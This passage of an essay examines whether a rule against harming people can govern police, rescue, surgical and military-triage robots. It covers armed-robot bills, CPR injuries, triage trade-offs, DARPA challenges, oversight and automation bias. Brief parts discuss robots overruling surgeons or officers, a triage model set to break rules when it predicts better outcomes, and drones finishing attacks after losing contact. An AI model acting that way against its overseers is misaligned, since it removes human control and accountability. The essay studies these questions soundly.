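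The House passed the bill by 155 votes to 1 on 20 May 2026. The Senate sent it to its Ways and Means Committee the next day, and LegiScan's *MA H5444* (2026) shows it still there at the end of August, after the formal session ended on 31 July. *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore* (Healy, 2026) explains that new rules let legislators hold formal sessions after July on bills in conference committees, which reconcile House and Senate versions, but this bill had not reached that stage. It could still pass in an informal session before the new legislature meets in January 2027, though a single objection is usually enough to stop a bill in those sessions.

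In July 2024 the Senate added an earlier version of the ban on armed robots to an economic development bill, according to Senator Michael Moore's *Senate Approves $2.86 Billion to Boost Life Sciences*. That version did not become law either, and the separate House bill lapsed that December.

California's legislature went further in 2024, when both chambers unanimously passed a bill on armed robots. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because he thought it would keep police from using robots in ways that could do good, including some uses of force. A New York City councillor proposed a broader rule in 2026. CBS News' *NYC Council member wants to ban NYPD from attempting to arm robots* reports that it would stop police from arming robots or using them in any way likely to cause physical injury. The word "likely" sets a rough threshold of risk, which the First Law lacks. The rule would still prevent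 a robot from breaking the attacker's wrist, and it would not apply to drones.

### Should police have armed robots at all?

EFF would close most of these gaps by removing the exceptions. It has opposed arming police robots since 2021, whether a person or an AI controls them and no matter how mild the weapon is. In June 2026 it called on cities not to buy armed drones or robots, and on lawmakers to ban multi-purpose ones from doing any bodily harm. The ban would cover pepper spray, rubber bullets, Tasers and deliberate collisions as well as lethal weapons. EFF considers San Francisco's ban too narrow because it covers only deadly force.

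EFF objects to the school drones on practical grounds. A gunman who shoots at a small moving drone may hit the children running away behind it, and the company's demonstrations show drones crashing into mannequins that neither move nor shoot. EFF also expects "mission creep", in which police use equipment bought for emergencies in ordinary work. Before San Francisco's vote in 2022, it pointed to military-grade drones flying over protests. On 30 November 2026 EFF published a list of requirements for legislation. *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* (Guariglia, 2026) warned that Americans had no laws protecting them from police use of armed drones and robots.

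Supporters of police robots can point to Dallas, where no more officers died once the robot went in. The National Police Association (2026), an advocacy group, says that drones can reach a scene within seconds or minutes and show officers what they are facing. But the federal pilot programme it supports would equip the drones only with non-lethal devices such as cameras and sensors. Singh argues that humanoids could relieve understaffed departments, but he wants them for traffic, translation and minor reports, and notes that the public accepts robots less readily when they use force. The arguments from these two police sources support using robots much more strongly than arming them.

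The Policing Project, a research centre that wants regulation, sets out the arguments for and against arming police robots. Officers may use force more readily on someone they see on a screen than on someone in front of them, and weapons can misfire or be hacked. Supporters of arming robots do not want to lose a valuable tool, but an accident with an unregulated armed robot could turn the public against all police robots, including those that search for missing people.

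Research on the weapons police officers carry supports both sides of the debate. In 2009, John MacDonald and colleagues reported on more than 24,000 uses of force by 12 American police departments. They found that Tasers and pepper spray were each associated with more than 60% lower odds of injury to suspects, which supports the case for giving a robot something milder than explosives or a steel grip. But in a trial with the City of London Police, published in 2019, Barak Ariel and colleagues found that officers used force 48% more often on shifts when they carried Tasers. The officers rarely fired the Tasers, so most of the extra force was of other kinds.

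Neither result shows what a robot would do. A remote operator has less to fear than an officer on foot and so might use less force, or might use more because the suspect seems less real. Until this is known, the strongest case for an armed robot is a siege like the one in Dallas, and such sieges are very rare. In most sieges, an unarmed robot can carry in a telephone, show officers where the gunman is and give them more time to persuade him to come out.

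## What would firefighting and rescue robots have to do?

A harm-avoidance rule could cause problems for rescue robots as well as police robots, even though rescuers almost never want to hurt anyone. Some ways of saving a life also do damage. Rescuers with more casualties than they can help have to leave some of them, and a tactic that clears smoke from one part of a building can send it into another.

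### Breaking ribs to save a life

To keep blood moving when someone's heart has stopped, a rescuer pushes the chest down at least 5 cm, 100 to 120 times a minute. In *Rib fractures and other injuries after cardiopulmonary resuscitation for non-traumatic cardiac arrest*, Van Wijck, Prins and colleagues (2024) pooled 74 studies of more than 16,000 patients and found broken ribs in 55% and a broken breastbone in 24%. Many of those patients had died, but broken ribs are similarly common among survivors. *Rib fractures after chest compressions for cardiac arrest* reports them in half of the intensive-care patients who had a chest scan.

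A robot that obeyed the action clause literally would refuse to start chest compressions, because they would probably break a bone. The counterfactual definition of harm permits compressions as long as the heart really has stopped, just as it permits a life-saving amputation.

Ambulance crews can already strap on a device that compresses the patient's chest automatically. Van Wijck and colleagues found that injuries were 1.36 times as common with such devices as with manual compressions, though the difference may arise partly because crews use the devices in longer resuscitations. The device has no rule about harm and does not need one, because the person who straps it on has already decided that the patient needs it.

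### Dragging the casualty out of the smoke

The woman at the foot of the burning staircase is a harder case, because the robot doesn't know whether her neck is broken. Suppose she is unconscious. *Benefit and Harm in the Early Management of Suspected Cervical Spine Injury* (Al Zareeni, Azzabi and Pillai, 2026) gives a rate of neck injury of 3.7% among trauma patients and 7.7% among those too drowsy or unresponsive to examine properly. A fall of more than two metres roughly doubles the odds, so 15% is a reasonable guess for her.

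The robot also needs to know how often moving an injured neck makes the damage worse, and the evidence on this is poor. *Does turning trauma patients with an unstable spinal injury* traces the traditional caution to a few old reports. In a 1957 report, one patient in ten developed new or worse symptoms at some point after the injury, but the report did not link these to any particular event. A 1966 report found delayed symptoms in 29 of 958 patients with spinal injuries.

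Recent figures are much lower than the old figure of one in ten because they cover everyone whose neck might be injured. *Cervical spine immobilisation following blunt trauma in pre-hospital and emergency care* describes a study of 2,036 such patients in which nine got worse after reaching hospital, only two of them because of a spinal injury. *Effect of prehospital cervical spine immobilization on mortality and neurological outcome* puts the prevalence of later deterioration at 0.025%. But none of these patients were dragged from a fire by a robot, so one in ten is a sensible figure to plan with.

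If paralysis counts as half as bad as death, the robot can calculate how dangerous the smoke must be to make dragging her the better choice. The last row assumes a much rougher route, where dragging paralyses half of people with broken necks.

| What the robot believes | Chance that dragging paralyses her | Drag her if staying adds more than this to her risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| She is unconscious | 0.8% | 0.4 percentage points |
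| She is unconscious after a long fall | 1.5% | 0.75 points |
| Her neck is certainly broken | 10% | 5 points |
| Her neck is broken and the way out is over rubble | 50% | 25 points |

In a stairwell filling with smoke, a few more minutes would very probably add more than 5 points, so the robot should usually drag her even if it knows her neck is broken. To be confident of that, it would have to estimate how quickly the smoke is thickening, how long getting out will take, and whether a crew with a stretcher could reach her sooner.

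It would also have to do this fast. If the smoke adds one percentage point to her risk of death every ten seconds, and she has fallen a long way, the robot has less than eight seconds to decide before the delay harms her more than dragging her would. Clarke calls the general problem "paralysis by analysis". A robot that stops to collect more data may find a better plan, but the person may die in the meantime. Designers could do most of this arithmetic in advance and have the robot drag people out of thick smoke by default.

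Strapping her to a board first would take time and may not protect her spine. Al Zareeni and colleagues report that immobilising patients before they reach hospital has never been shown to prevent neurological damage or death. The closest thing to a controlled comparison involved 334 patients at one hospital, all immobilised, and 120 at another, none immobilised. The patients who weren't immobilised had less disability, though the two groups may have differed in other ways. Smoke can also threaten her spine by depriving her of oxygen. *Multiple trauma management in mountain environments*, a guideline for doctors, lists lack of oxygen among the causes of further damage to an injured spinal cord.

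Clarke's robot, which is untrained in first aid, makes the opposite mistake when it moves an accident victim and breaks the person's spinal cord. With no fire, waiting for an ambulance might add almost nothing to the victim's risk of death, so even the small risks in the table would be too high. Both robots could be trying to follow the same rule against harm, but the outcome depends on whether the robot knows what smoke and movement do to a body.

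Training a rescue robot helps only if the medical advice it learns is right. Doctors have recommended spinal immobilisation since the middle of the twentieth century, and a robot trained on that advice might have left the woman in the smoke while it looked for a board. British and Danish experts have since moved away from routine rigid collars, while the mountain guideline still calls for restricting spinal movement in anyone with altered consciousness. A rescue robot would need medical updates, and somebody would have to choose between conflicting guidelines.

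### Leaving people who might have lived

After a bombing or a train crash, rescuers triage casualties, sorting them by how urgently they need treatment. Many triage systems put some living patients last because they are unlikely to survive and treating them would take time that could save others. The inaction clause forbids this, because the robot would be letting each of those patients come to harm.

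Suppose a robot has 20 minutes before help arrives. One man needs all 20 and would then have a 5% chance of living. Two women need 10 minutes each, which would raise each woman's chance from 20% to 80%. The expected number of survivors is 0.45 if the robot treats the man and 1.6 if it treats the women. It should treat the women, but either choice breaks the rule.

Clarke reports that Asimov exempted a robot from the First Law if it knew it was powerless to prevent a harm. Such a robot would not destroy itself in a vain attempt, and it could leave someone whom nobody could save. But the man has a 5% chance, so the robot is not powerless, and strictly it must go to him as well.

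Even a proper examination can lead to deaths by delaying care for others. *Validation of secondary triage algorithms for mass casualty incidents* compares two procedures for sorting casualties. One takes 42 seconds for each lightly injured person, and the other takes 10. If 60 of 100 casualties are lightly injured, the slower procedure spends 42 minutes on them and the faster one 10. A robot designed to avoid missing any injury would choose the slower procedure, and someone at the end of the queue could bleed to death.

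Some triage choices have no agreed answer. In the Moment, a programme that DARPA (2022), the Pentagon's research agency, launched for such situations, handles disagreement by having an AI imitate a particular expert instead of looking for the correct choice. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, measured four things on which medics differ:

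- how far they put patients who were to blame for the situation behind those who were not
- how far they favour their own unit
- how much they protect themselves
- whether they stay with a patient or go to look for others

According to *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, an account by Kitware, one of the contractors, a language model rates how strongly each choice of patient reflects these attributes. A simple calculation, not the model, then selects the option closest to the chosen medic's profile.

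The researchers tested this on 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. They measured each participant's attributes, then showed them decisions made by three AIs: one matched to those attributes, one unmatched and one set to differ. Participants delegated to the matched AI 85% of the time when choosing between it and the unmatched one. Trust rose only weakly with similarity, with a correlation of about 0.2, so other factors explained most of the variation in trust. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran its own trial in October 2025, telling participants only afterwards that the "medic" they were judging was AI. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026, gave no results.

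These experiments measure whether medics would trust the AI, not whether it treats patients fairly. An AI also should not copy some of the preferences that medics disagree about. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which wounded soldiers are treated, so software should not copy a medic's preference for his own unit. Designers can just as easily set how readily a model breaks rules. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* includes instructions that make a triage model readier to break a rule when it predicts that following the rule would lead to a worse outcome. A harm-avoidance rule would do little to constrain a robot with that setting. Copying a respected medic is reasonable for questions such as whether to stay or search, where *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024) seems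 right that no single gold standard exists. But what happened to the man with a 5% chance would then depend on which medic's profile the robot was using.

### Moving the danger, and people who won't move

Firefighters open roofs and windows to let out smoke and heat, but the openings also let in air, and the fire tends to move towards them. If a robot breaks a back-bedroom window to clear smoke from the stairs for a family, it may draw the fire towards a man hiding in that bedroom. Closing the door of a burning room protects people in the corridor but can cut off anyone still inside. Outdoors, crews sometimes burn vegetation ahead of a wildfire to remove its fuel, but a change of wind can carry the fire they set towards houses.

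The doctrine of double effect suits these cases better than it suits police work. Breaking the window would clear the stairs just as well if the bedroom were empty, so the danger to the man is a side effect and not a means, and the robot may break the window if doing so saves enough people. But the robot may have trouble finding out whether he is there. Asimov's amended law, which forbids only knowingly causing harm, would give the robot a perverse reason not to check. A good rule would require a quick search first, or at least a look through a thermal camera, unless the family could not wait.

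A person may also refuse to leave, perhaps because his dog is upstairs. The inaction clause requires the robot to carry him out, and the action clause forbids hurting him if he struggles. A hospital would respect the refusal of an adult who understood the danger. But smoke contains carbon monoxide, which confuses people, so a refusal in a burning house is weaker evidence of what someone wants, and the robot has only seconds to assess it. Staying can also endanger firefighters who come back for him. A defensible default would be to warn him plainly, show him the way out, tell the crew where he is and go on to the next person, carrying him only if he seems confused. The robot would still have to judge his state of mind, as it would with the worker who refuses an amputation.

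### Robots that keep their distance

Few of the machines that fire services use would face these choices. During the Notre-Dame fire in April 2019, Paris firefighters steered Colossus, a tracked robot with a water cannon, into the cathedral because the building was too dangerous for people. The Los Angeles Fire Department introduced a similar remote-controlled machine in 2020. Newsroom America's *DHS Tests Robot Dog and Wireless Networks to Extend First Responders' Reach* (2026) describes a trial in El Paso of Cerberus, a four-legged robot with cameras, an arm and room for environmental sensors. Responders steer it into places that may be hazardous and watch from a distance. People control all these machines remotely, so the operator decides where the water goes or which door to open.

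The DARPA Triage Challenge, a three-year competition that ended in November 2026, tested more independent robots. In *When a Catastrophe Is Too Big or Dangerous*, Tucker (2026) describes watching a rehearsal near Washington in which drones and robot dogs searched a staged pile-up for ten minutes before the medics went in. The robots photographed victims, assessed their injuries and sent a map to the medics' tablets.

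Teams in the final first had to find casualties, spot the most urgent injuries within five minutes, describe wounds in detail and measure vital signs from a distance. The best teams then worked alongside medics. In DARPA's scoring for that stage, half the marks were for machines locating and sorting casualties quickly and accurately, a fifth for medics treating severely injured people in time, and the rest for evacuating the right people. False alarms lowered scores in the early rounds. The scoring rewards a team for the number of people it helps, so a team that spent all its time on one hopeless case would do badly.

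The University of Maryland's RoboScout won the $1.5 million prize (Herschbach, *UMD's Team RoboScout Wins $1.5M DARPA Triage*, 2026). Its robots and medics found every casualty, while medics working without robots found about half (Infobae, *Un equipo universitario ganó USD 1,5 millones con perros robot y drones*, 2026). People controlled the robots manually for almost 40% of each run, just within the limit for a bonus that required 60% autonomy.

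TecnoAndroid's *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* reports that the team stopped treating people five minutes before the end of the final to review its priorities, and caught three cases of hidden internal bleeding. A robot bound by the inaction clause could not have agreed to that pause, because patients in front of it still needed help.

The contest is good evidence that robots can find people whom medics would miss. It is weaker evidence about diagnosis, because the casualties were mostly actors in make-up. They could not fake an abnormal pulse, so the organisers tested vital-sign readings on people pedalling exercise bikes and on endurance athletes with slow heart rates. UA.News' *Zespół z Maryland wygrał 1,5 mln dolarów w konkursie DARPA* reports that Jeremy Pamplin, the doctor who runs the programme, wants the models checked against data from real trauma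 patients.

The rules also required ground robots to stay at least two metres from every casualty, and drones at least six. A robot dog could therefore measure the pulse of a woman who was bleeding to death, send the reading to a medic and walk away to find the next person. That breaks the inaction clause if the robot could have pressed on the wound, but assessing people and moving on is what made the robots useful. Since they never touched anyone, they could not break a rib or damage a spine, although a medic could still go to somebody else because of a wrong assessment.

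Pamplin sees physical rescue as the next step, but warns that a robot could injure or kill people if it moves them without knowing exactly what is wrong with them. Waiting for an exact diagnosis would be wrong in thick smoke, but he is right about most other casualties. DARPA has already asked companies for designs for small robots that could link together to drag a wounded soldier 10 metres on to a stretcher, inject drugs or form a splint (Peck, 2026, *DARPA launches search for robot medics to treat battlefield casualties*).

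The agency also wants robots that can clamp themselves around a limb as a "smart tourniquet", without a person controlling them. Such a robot would have to risk harming a patient to save them. A tourniquet saves a life by cutting off the blood to an arm or leg, but the patient can lose the limb if it stays on too long.

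## Should a person always make the decision to harm?

An autonomous robotic tourniquet would decide when to risk a patient's limb, but most machines now in use leave such decisions to a surgeon, a police officer or a firefighter. Designers could make this a principle, so that the robot keeps its rule against harming people and only a person may decide to hurt anyone.

Even if a person always makes the decision to harm, the rule has to change, because the First Law forbids a robot to injure people no matter who gives the order. The new rule would have to forbid a robot to decide to injure people, but allow it to injure them when a person has made that decision. How much this rule protects anyone depends on what the person does.

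### Moving the robot, approving its actions or supervising it

The police in Dallas and the surgeons in San Diego used teleoperation, in which a person directs the robot's every movement. The robot makes no choices, so a rule about its choices doesn't restrict what it does.

A robot that needs approval works out what to do but asks before it hurts anyone. At the railway station, it might send an officer a picture of the man with the knife and ask for permission to break the man's wrist. A supervised robot would break the man's wrist unless the officer stopped it.

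The difference matters most when the officer does nothing. If she is looking at another screen, the robot that needs approval leaves the woman undefended. The supervised robot stops the man, but if he was holding an umbrella, it breaks his wrist without anyone deciding to hurt him. Supervision therefore still requires changing the robot's rule to cover when it may injure people, with all the exceptions that implies, and the person can only correct the robot's mistakes.

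Some systems combine these arrangements. The robot that removed rabbits' appendixes moved its instruments under supervision, but it could switch on the cutting current only if the operator allowed it.

### Should the robot be able to refuse?

Suppose a hospital puts a harm-avoidance rule into a teleoperated surgical robot and lets it overrule the surgeon. To be useful, the rule has to block some commands and allow others. A robot that applied it literally would block the first incision, making surgery impossible. But if the robot never overruled the surgeon, the patient would be no safer than with an ordinary scalpel.

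A robot can most easily block commands that depart from a plan the surgeon has already approved. With Mako, a robot for joint replacement, the surgeon guides the saw, and the arm resists when the blade reaches the edge of the planned cut. This limit works because it depends on the plan, not on whether cutting bone injures the patient.

Letting the robot judge whether the surgeon is making a mistake is harder. Suppose one command in 1,000 is wrong, and the robot's check catches 90% of the wrong commands but also blocks 1% of the right ones. In 100,000 commands, it would stop 90 mistakes and 999 correct movements. If the surgeon couldn't override it, some of those 999 blocks would leave an artery half cut. The robot could ask her to confirm instead, but 11 of every 12 warnings would be false, and she would soon learn to dismiss them. Doctors already dismiss warnings from prescription software.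 A 2006 research review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts.

A police force has a stronger reason to want its robots to refuse some orders, because an officer may give an order out of anger. A robot could cap the force of its grip whatever the officer commanded, or refuse to strike somebody who was lying still with empty hands. Such limits would prevent some of the worst abuses, but the robot could not use them to judge whether the officer was right to order it to break a standing man's wrist.

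### Rules for people instead of robots

Murphy and Woods, who argued in *Beyond Asimov* that the Laws are hard to apply to real robots, had a deeper objection to the First Law. It makes the robot responsible for safety, but legally a robot is a product, and after an accident people look for whoever built, instructed or failed to supervise it. In 2009 they proposed three replacement laws:

- A human may not deploy a robot unless the people and the robot, working together, meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.
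- "A robot must respond to humans as appropriate for their roles."
- A robot must have enough autonomy to protect itself, provided that this allows a smooth transfer of control to others and is consistent with the other two laws.

The law about roles fixes a fault in Asimov's law, which let anyone give a robot orders. Murphy and Woods suggest that a robot might ignore a hacker, and might ask someone who exceeds their authority to have a superior confirm the request. In an operating theatre, it would obey the surgeon but not a visitor.

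Murphy and Woods's third law concerns handovers of control between a person and a robot. They warn that clumsy handovers cause accidents, and they do not think the person should always have complete control. Some aircraft block commands that would take them outside safe limits, because a pilot may have too little time to react. Designers have to decide beforehand which situations call for a handover and who should then be in charge.

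These laws would allow the amputation and the broken wrist if professional standards did. That is sensible for surgery, which has detailed standards for both the surgeon and the equipment. It helps much less with police robots, because the law on police force assumes a human officer, and people disagree about whether a robot should use force at all.

British academics and industry experts reached a similar position in September 2010, at a meeting organised by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and another research council. Their five rules became known as the EPSRC principles. *Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016) explains that the rules address the people who design, sell and use robots. They make humans the responsible agents and require robots to comply with existing law as far as practicable. They also require that people be able to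 find out who is responsible for any robot, perhaps through a register like the one for cars.

The drafters wanted to stop people from blaming the machine. *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (Bryson, 2016) reports that the academics agreed the greatest moral hazard was how readily people identify with robots. Companies and governments could exploit this by presenting a robot as responsible for human lives.

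The first EPSRC principle forbids designing robots "solely or primarily to kill or harm humans", except in the interests of national security. It doesn't mention the police. A patrol robot that could break a wrist if necessary would probably comply, because harming people isn't its main purpose. A robot built around a Taser probably wouldn't, unless police work counts as national security. Stopping a terrorist might count, but stopping an ordinary knife attack would fit the term only loosely.

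The principle covers a robot's design, not its use, so the bomb-disposal robot that killed a man in Dallas would have complied with it. The rule that robots must operate within the law would have to cover that case. The drafters were stricter about self-protection, deleting a phrase that would have let owners build in "self defence". Boden and colleagues conclude that no robot should be armed to protect itself, for example with electric shocks against vandals.

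Sharkey (2017), in *Why robots should not be delegated with the decision to kill*, criticizes the national-security exception on ethical and legal grounds. The exception fits poorly with the rest of the document because it relaxes the ban where robots are likely to do the most harm. The principles also do not require that a person approve each injury, only that someone be responsible afterwards, which is compatible with all three kinds of control.

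### Someone to answer for the injury

The best argument for having a person decide is that somebody can then be asked to justify the decision. If an officer approves a robot's use of force against a man who turns out to be a cook running for a train, a court can ask what she saw on her screen and whether a reasonable officer would have done the same. She can lose her job or go to prison, whereas none of this would mean much to the robot.

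The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". If neither the maker nor the operator could have predicted what the machine would do, it seems unfair to blame either. Robert Sparrow applied this to autonomous weapons in 2007 and concluded that using them is wrong, because somebody must be justly responsible for deaths in war.

The gap in responsibility is smaller than it first appears. A police force that put an unpredictable robot on a crowded platform made a reckless decision, even if it could not have known which passenger would be hurt. Courts can also order a manufacturer to pay compensation without proof that anyone there was at fault. But besides money, the cook may want to know who thought he deserved a broken wrist, and if the robot was autonomous, it may be that nobody did.

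A person can also change her mind for reasons no designer foresaw. Heyns wanted people facing lethal force to be able to appeal to a human. Teleoperation allows this if the robot has a microphone and the officer controlling it is listening.

### When the signal drops or time runs out

Rescue robots often work where radio signals are poor. In October 2011 Quince, a robot surveying the damaged Fukushima nuclear plant, lost contact with its operators when its communications cable failed, and they had to abandon it inside a reactor building. Murphy and Woods complained that robots often lacked even a routine for returning home when the signal failed. A robot carrying a casualty would need a better response to a lost signal than stopping where it was.

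A long delay can be as bad for remote surgery as a lost connection. Song Xu and colleagues tested people on a surgical simulator in 2014 and concluded that delays of up to 200 milliseconds were ideal, while operating became very difficult at 800 milliseconds and above. A distant surgeon amputating the worker's leg would therefore need a fast, reliable link.

In the knife attack, even a perfect link may not leave enough time. Dennis Tueller, an American police instructor, found in 1983 that a man could charge about 6.4 metres in 1.5 seconds. If the attacker starts that far from the woman, and the picture and the officer's reply each take 0.2 seconds to travel, 1.1 seconds remain for the officer to recognise the knife and press a button and for the robot to reach the attacker. Murphy and Woods compare this kind of remote control to making an astronaut ask mission control for permission to duck.

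Unreliable links between robots and their operators increase the pressure to remove the person from the decision. In Ukraine, jamming has cut so many drones off from their pilots that manufacturers have added software that can finish an attack after the signal drops. The same reasoning could lead a police force to let its robots act alone, but only when the link fails.

A person could instead make the decision in advance. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argued in 2018 that people can have meaningful control over a machine without approving each action. The machine must respond to the reasons that matter to them. Someone must also be answerable for what it does, and that person must understand both the machine and their responsibility for it. A fire service could meet these conditions by deciding that its robots should drag people out of thick smoke, because the decision depends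 mostly on facts that sensors can measure.

Advance approval is much riskier for the use of force. An officer could authorise a robot to step between two people, and perhaps to hold an attacker's arm, but decide herself whether it should break a bone. Mistakes would then usually do little damage. But the robot would sometimes fail to save a victim because it could not strike quickly enough, and a police force that adopted this policy should admit that.

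### Saying yes out of habit

When a robot has time to ask a person for a decision, the person may approve without thinking. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this in 2023 by giving 27 radiologists mammograms to rate, with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced fell from 82% to 46%.

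People have also deferred to machines about whom to kill. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait classified a British jet as an incoming missile. The battery's crew accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the system was largely automatic and that its operators had been trained to trust the software. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that Israeli officers often spent about 20 seconds reviewing each bombing target proposed by an AI system called Lavender, mainly to check that the target was male. Abraham's sources were unnamed intelligence officers, and the Israeli military said that its analysts examined targets independently.

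The habit a person forms depends on how often the robot is right. A surgical robot that asks before each cut will nearly always be right, so the surgeon learns to say yes. The station robot would raise about 180 false alarms for every attack, so the officer would learn to say no, and she might also say no during a real attack. Asking for approval less often would help both people pay attention to each request.

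Employers can also test whether their staff are still paying attention. Airports do this by inserting fake images of weapons into security screeners' X-rays. A police force could send its officers similar false requests, as long as the robot never acted on the answers.

Lawmakers have usually required only that a person be present. In 2022, Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is somewhat better. It requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to override or stop them, and that the systems be designed to help overseers stay aware of their tendency to rely on them too much. Awareness seems a weak remedy, though, since experienced radiologists presumably know that software makes mistakes but can still rely on it too much.

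### Blame without control

A person who approves a robot's decisions out of habit, or who has one second to object, may still take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology and its owners at the operator's expense.

The clearest example is a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, which killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road in March 2018. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver Uber employed to supervise the car had been looking at her phone. American accident investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause but also criticised Uber for doing too little about the known tendency of supervisors to stop paying attention.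 Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

The driver behaved badly, so hers is not a pure case of blame without control. But Uber had given her a job that people do poorly, and the company faced no criminal penalty when she did. Murphy and Woods noted in 2009 that manufacturers commonly blamed accidents on human error even when the machine had been operating by itself.

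Studies differ on how the public divides blame between people and machines. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes one experiment in which people held a self-driving car less responsible for an accident than a human driver, and another in which they judged a crash more harshly when automation caused it. Edmond Awad and colleagues found in 2020 that when a driver and a car shared control and both made mistakes, people blamed the car less than the driver. An officer who wrongly approved a robot's mistaken request to injure someone might therefore take most of the blame.

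Giving the decision to a person is fair only if she has enough information and time to refuse and her employer does not punish her for refusing. Otherwise, the police force or hospital that set up the arrangement should answer for the result.

### How people judge robots that do harm

In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Bigman and Gray found across nine studies that people did not want machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine or war. That supports keeping a person in charge. But when researchers describe a robot that has already made such a decision, people do not simply condemn it for harming someone.

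*Sacrifice One For the Good of Many* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) reports two online experiments with 316 people in all. Participants read about four miners on a runaway train in a coal mine. A repairman, or an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot", could save them by switching the train to a side track, where it would kill one other miner. Participants expected the robot, more than the man, to switch the train. They blamed the man more for switching than for doing nothing, but they did not blame the robot more for switching. A robot that let the four die because of a rule against harm might therefore get little credit for its restraint.

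Small changes to the story can remove this difference. In a 2016 follow-up, *Which Robot Am I Thinking About*, Malle and Scheutz added drawings and found the difference when the robot looked mechanical but not when it looked human. They also report that the difference can disappear if the story draws attention to the victim, for instance by saying that the robot would "direct the train toward the single miner". Their first experiment had 633 participants.

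Replications have also varied. In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz found that both American and Japanese participants judged a robot more harshly than a human for failing to act. But *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* cites another study by Komatsu in which people applied the same standard to robots and humans. In *AI in the Sky*, Malle's team asked about a drone missile strike that could kill a child but prevent a terrorist attack. More than 80% of the participants whose answers the paper reports thought the strike should go ahead, whether a human or a machine controlled the drone. They blamed a human pilot more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but blamed machines about equally for either.

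The 2015 mine story is also a poor model of police work. Scheutz and Malle point out that the single death in the story is a side effect, whereas a robot that breaks an attacker's wrist uses the injury as a means to stop the attack. The miner on the side track, unlike the attacker, has also done nothing wrong.

In *Innocence over utilitarianism*, Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues did vary who was guilty. In their story, two drunken motorboaters crash into a fisherman's boat, and a lifeguard has time to save either the motorboaters or the fisherman. Across eight experiments, the 3,752 participants generally judged a robot lifeguard more favourably for saving the innocent fisherman than for saving the two people who had caused the accident. When everybody was equally innocent or equally guilty, they preferred the robot to save two. People therefore seem to want robots to make the distinction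 between innocent and guilty that Clarke found missing from the First Law, at least when deciding whom to rescue.

In the experiments closest to medical work, described in *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues asked people to rate a nurse's conduct on a seven-point scale. The nurse, either human or robot, works in the year 2035 and has a patient who refuses medicine. A doctor has ordered the nurse to make sure the patient takes it, and the nurse either forces the patient to or disobeys.

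| Participants | What else the researchers varied | How much lower people rated the robot than the human for using force |
|---|---|---|
| 135 visitors to a Finnish library | Nothing | 0.97 points |
| 981 people online | Whether the nurse was competent | 0.58 if competent, 0.68 if not |
| 268 visitors to another Finnish library | Whether the patient died the next day | 0.56 if the patient lived, 0.70 if not |
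| 500 people online | Whether the doctor was a human or an AI | Lower, whichever doctor gave the order |

When the nurse respected the refusal, people generally rated the robot about as highly as the human. The extra disapproval of robots was consistent but modest. The interaction between the type of nurse (human or robot) and the nurse's decision accounted for 2% to 6% of the variation in ratings that other factors left unexplained.

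In the story, the medicine was also not absolutely necessary, which makes force hard to justify for any nurse. The results may therefore not apply to a patient who will die without treatment and cannot understand the danger. When other researchers adapted the story for 524 people, mostly Brazilians and Portuguese, the nurse insisted on the medicine but did not use force. Participants again preferred the nurse who respected the refusal, by 5.16 points to 4.54, but this time they judged the robot and the human similarly. People may object specifically to a robot using force on a patient, though the two studies differed in other ways too.

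In a later study, *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions*, Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues found that people approved less of withdrawing life support when an AI doctor was involved, even if it only recommended the withdrawal, than when a human doctor made the decision. Giving a person the final decision may therefore not be enough to win public acceptance.

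All these participants read stories in which they knew the facts, and nobody was actually hurt. Their answers cannot show how a patient would react to a robot holding his arm, or whether a jury would excuse a robot that had mistaken an umbrella for a knife. Public approval also doesn't settle whether it was right to injure someone. The answers may change as people get used to robots, and Malle's original participants gave theirs years before most people had talked to a capable AI.

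Laakasuo and colleagues also interviewed 30 residents of Finnish care homes, aged 69 to 97, who might soon meet a robot nurse. Many were so alarmed at the patient's loss of control that they forgot a robot was involved. Two-thirds held the doctor or the programmer responsible for the forced medication, and the residents were firm that the robot was not responsible. Some thought a human nurse would be worse, because she would know what she was doing. Others preferred a human nurse because she could ask the doctor what the order meant and explain it to the patient. A remote operator could do that too, but not if she had only a few seconds for each of a dozen robots.
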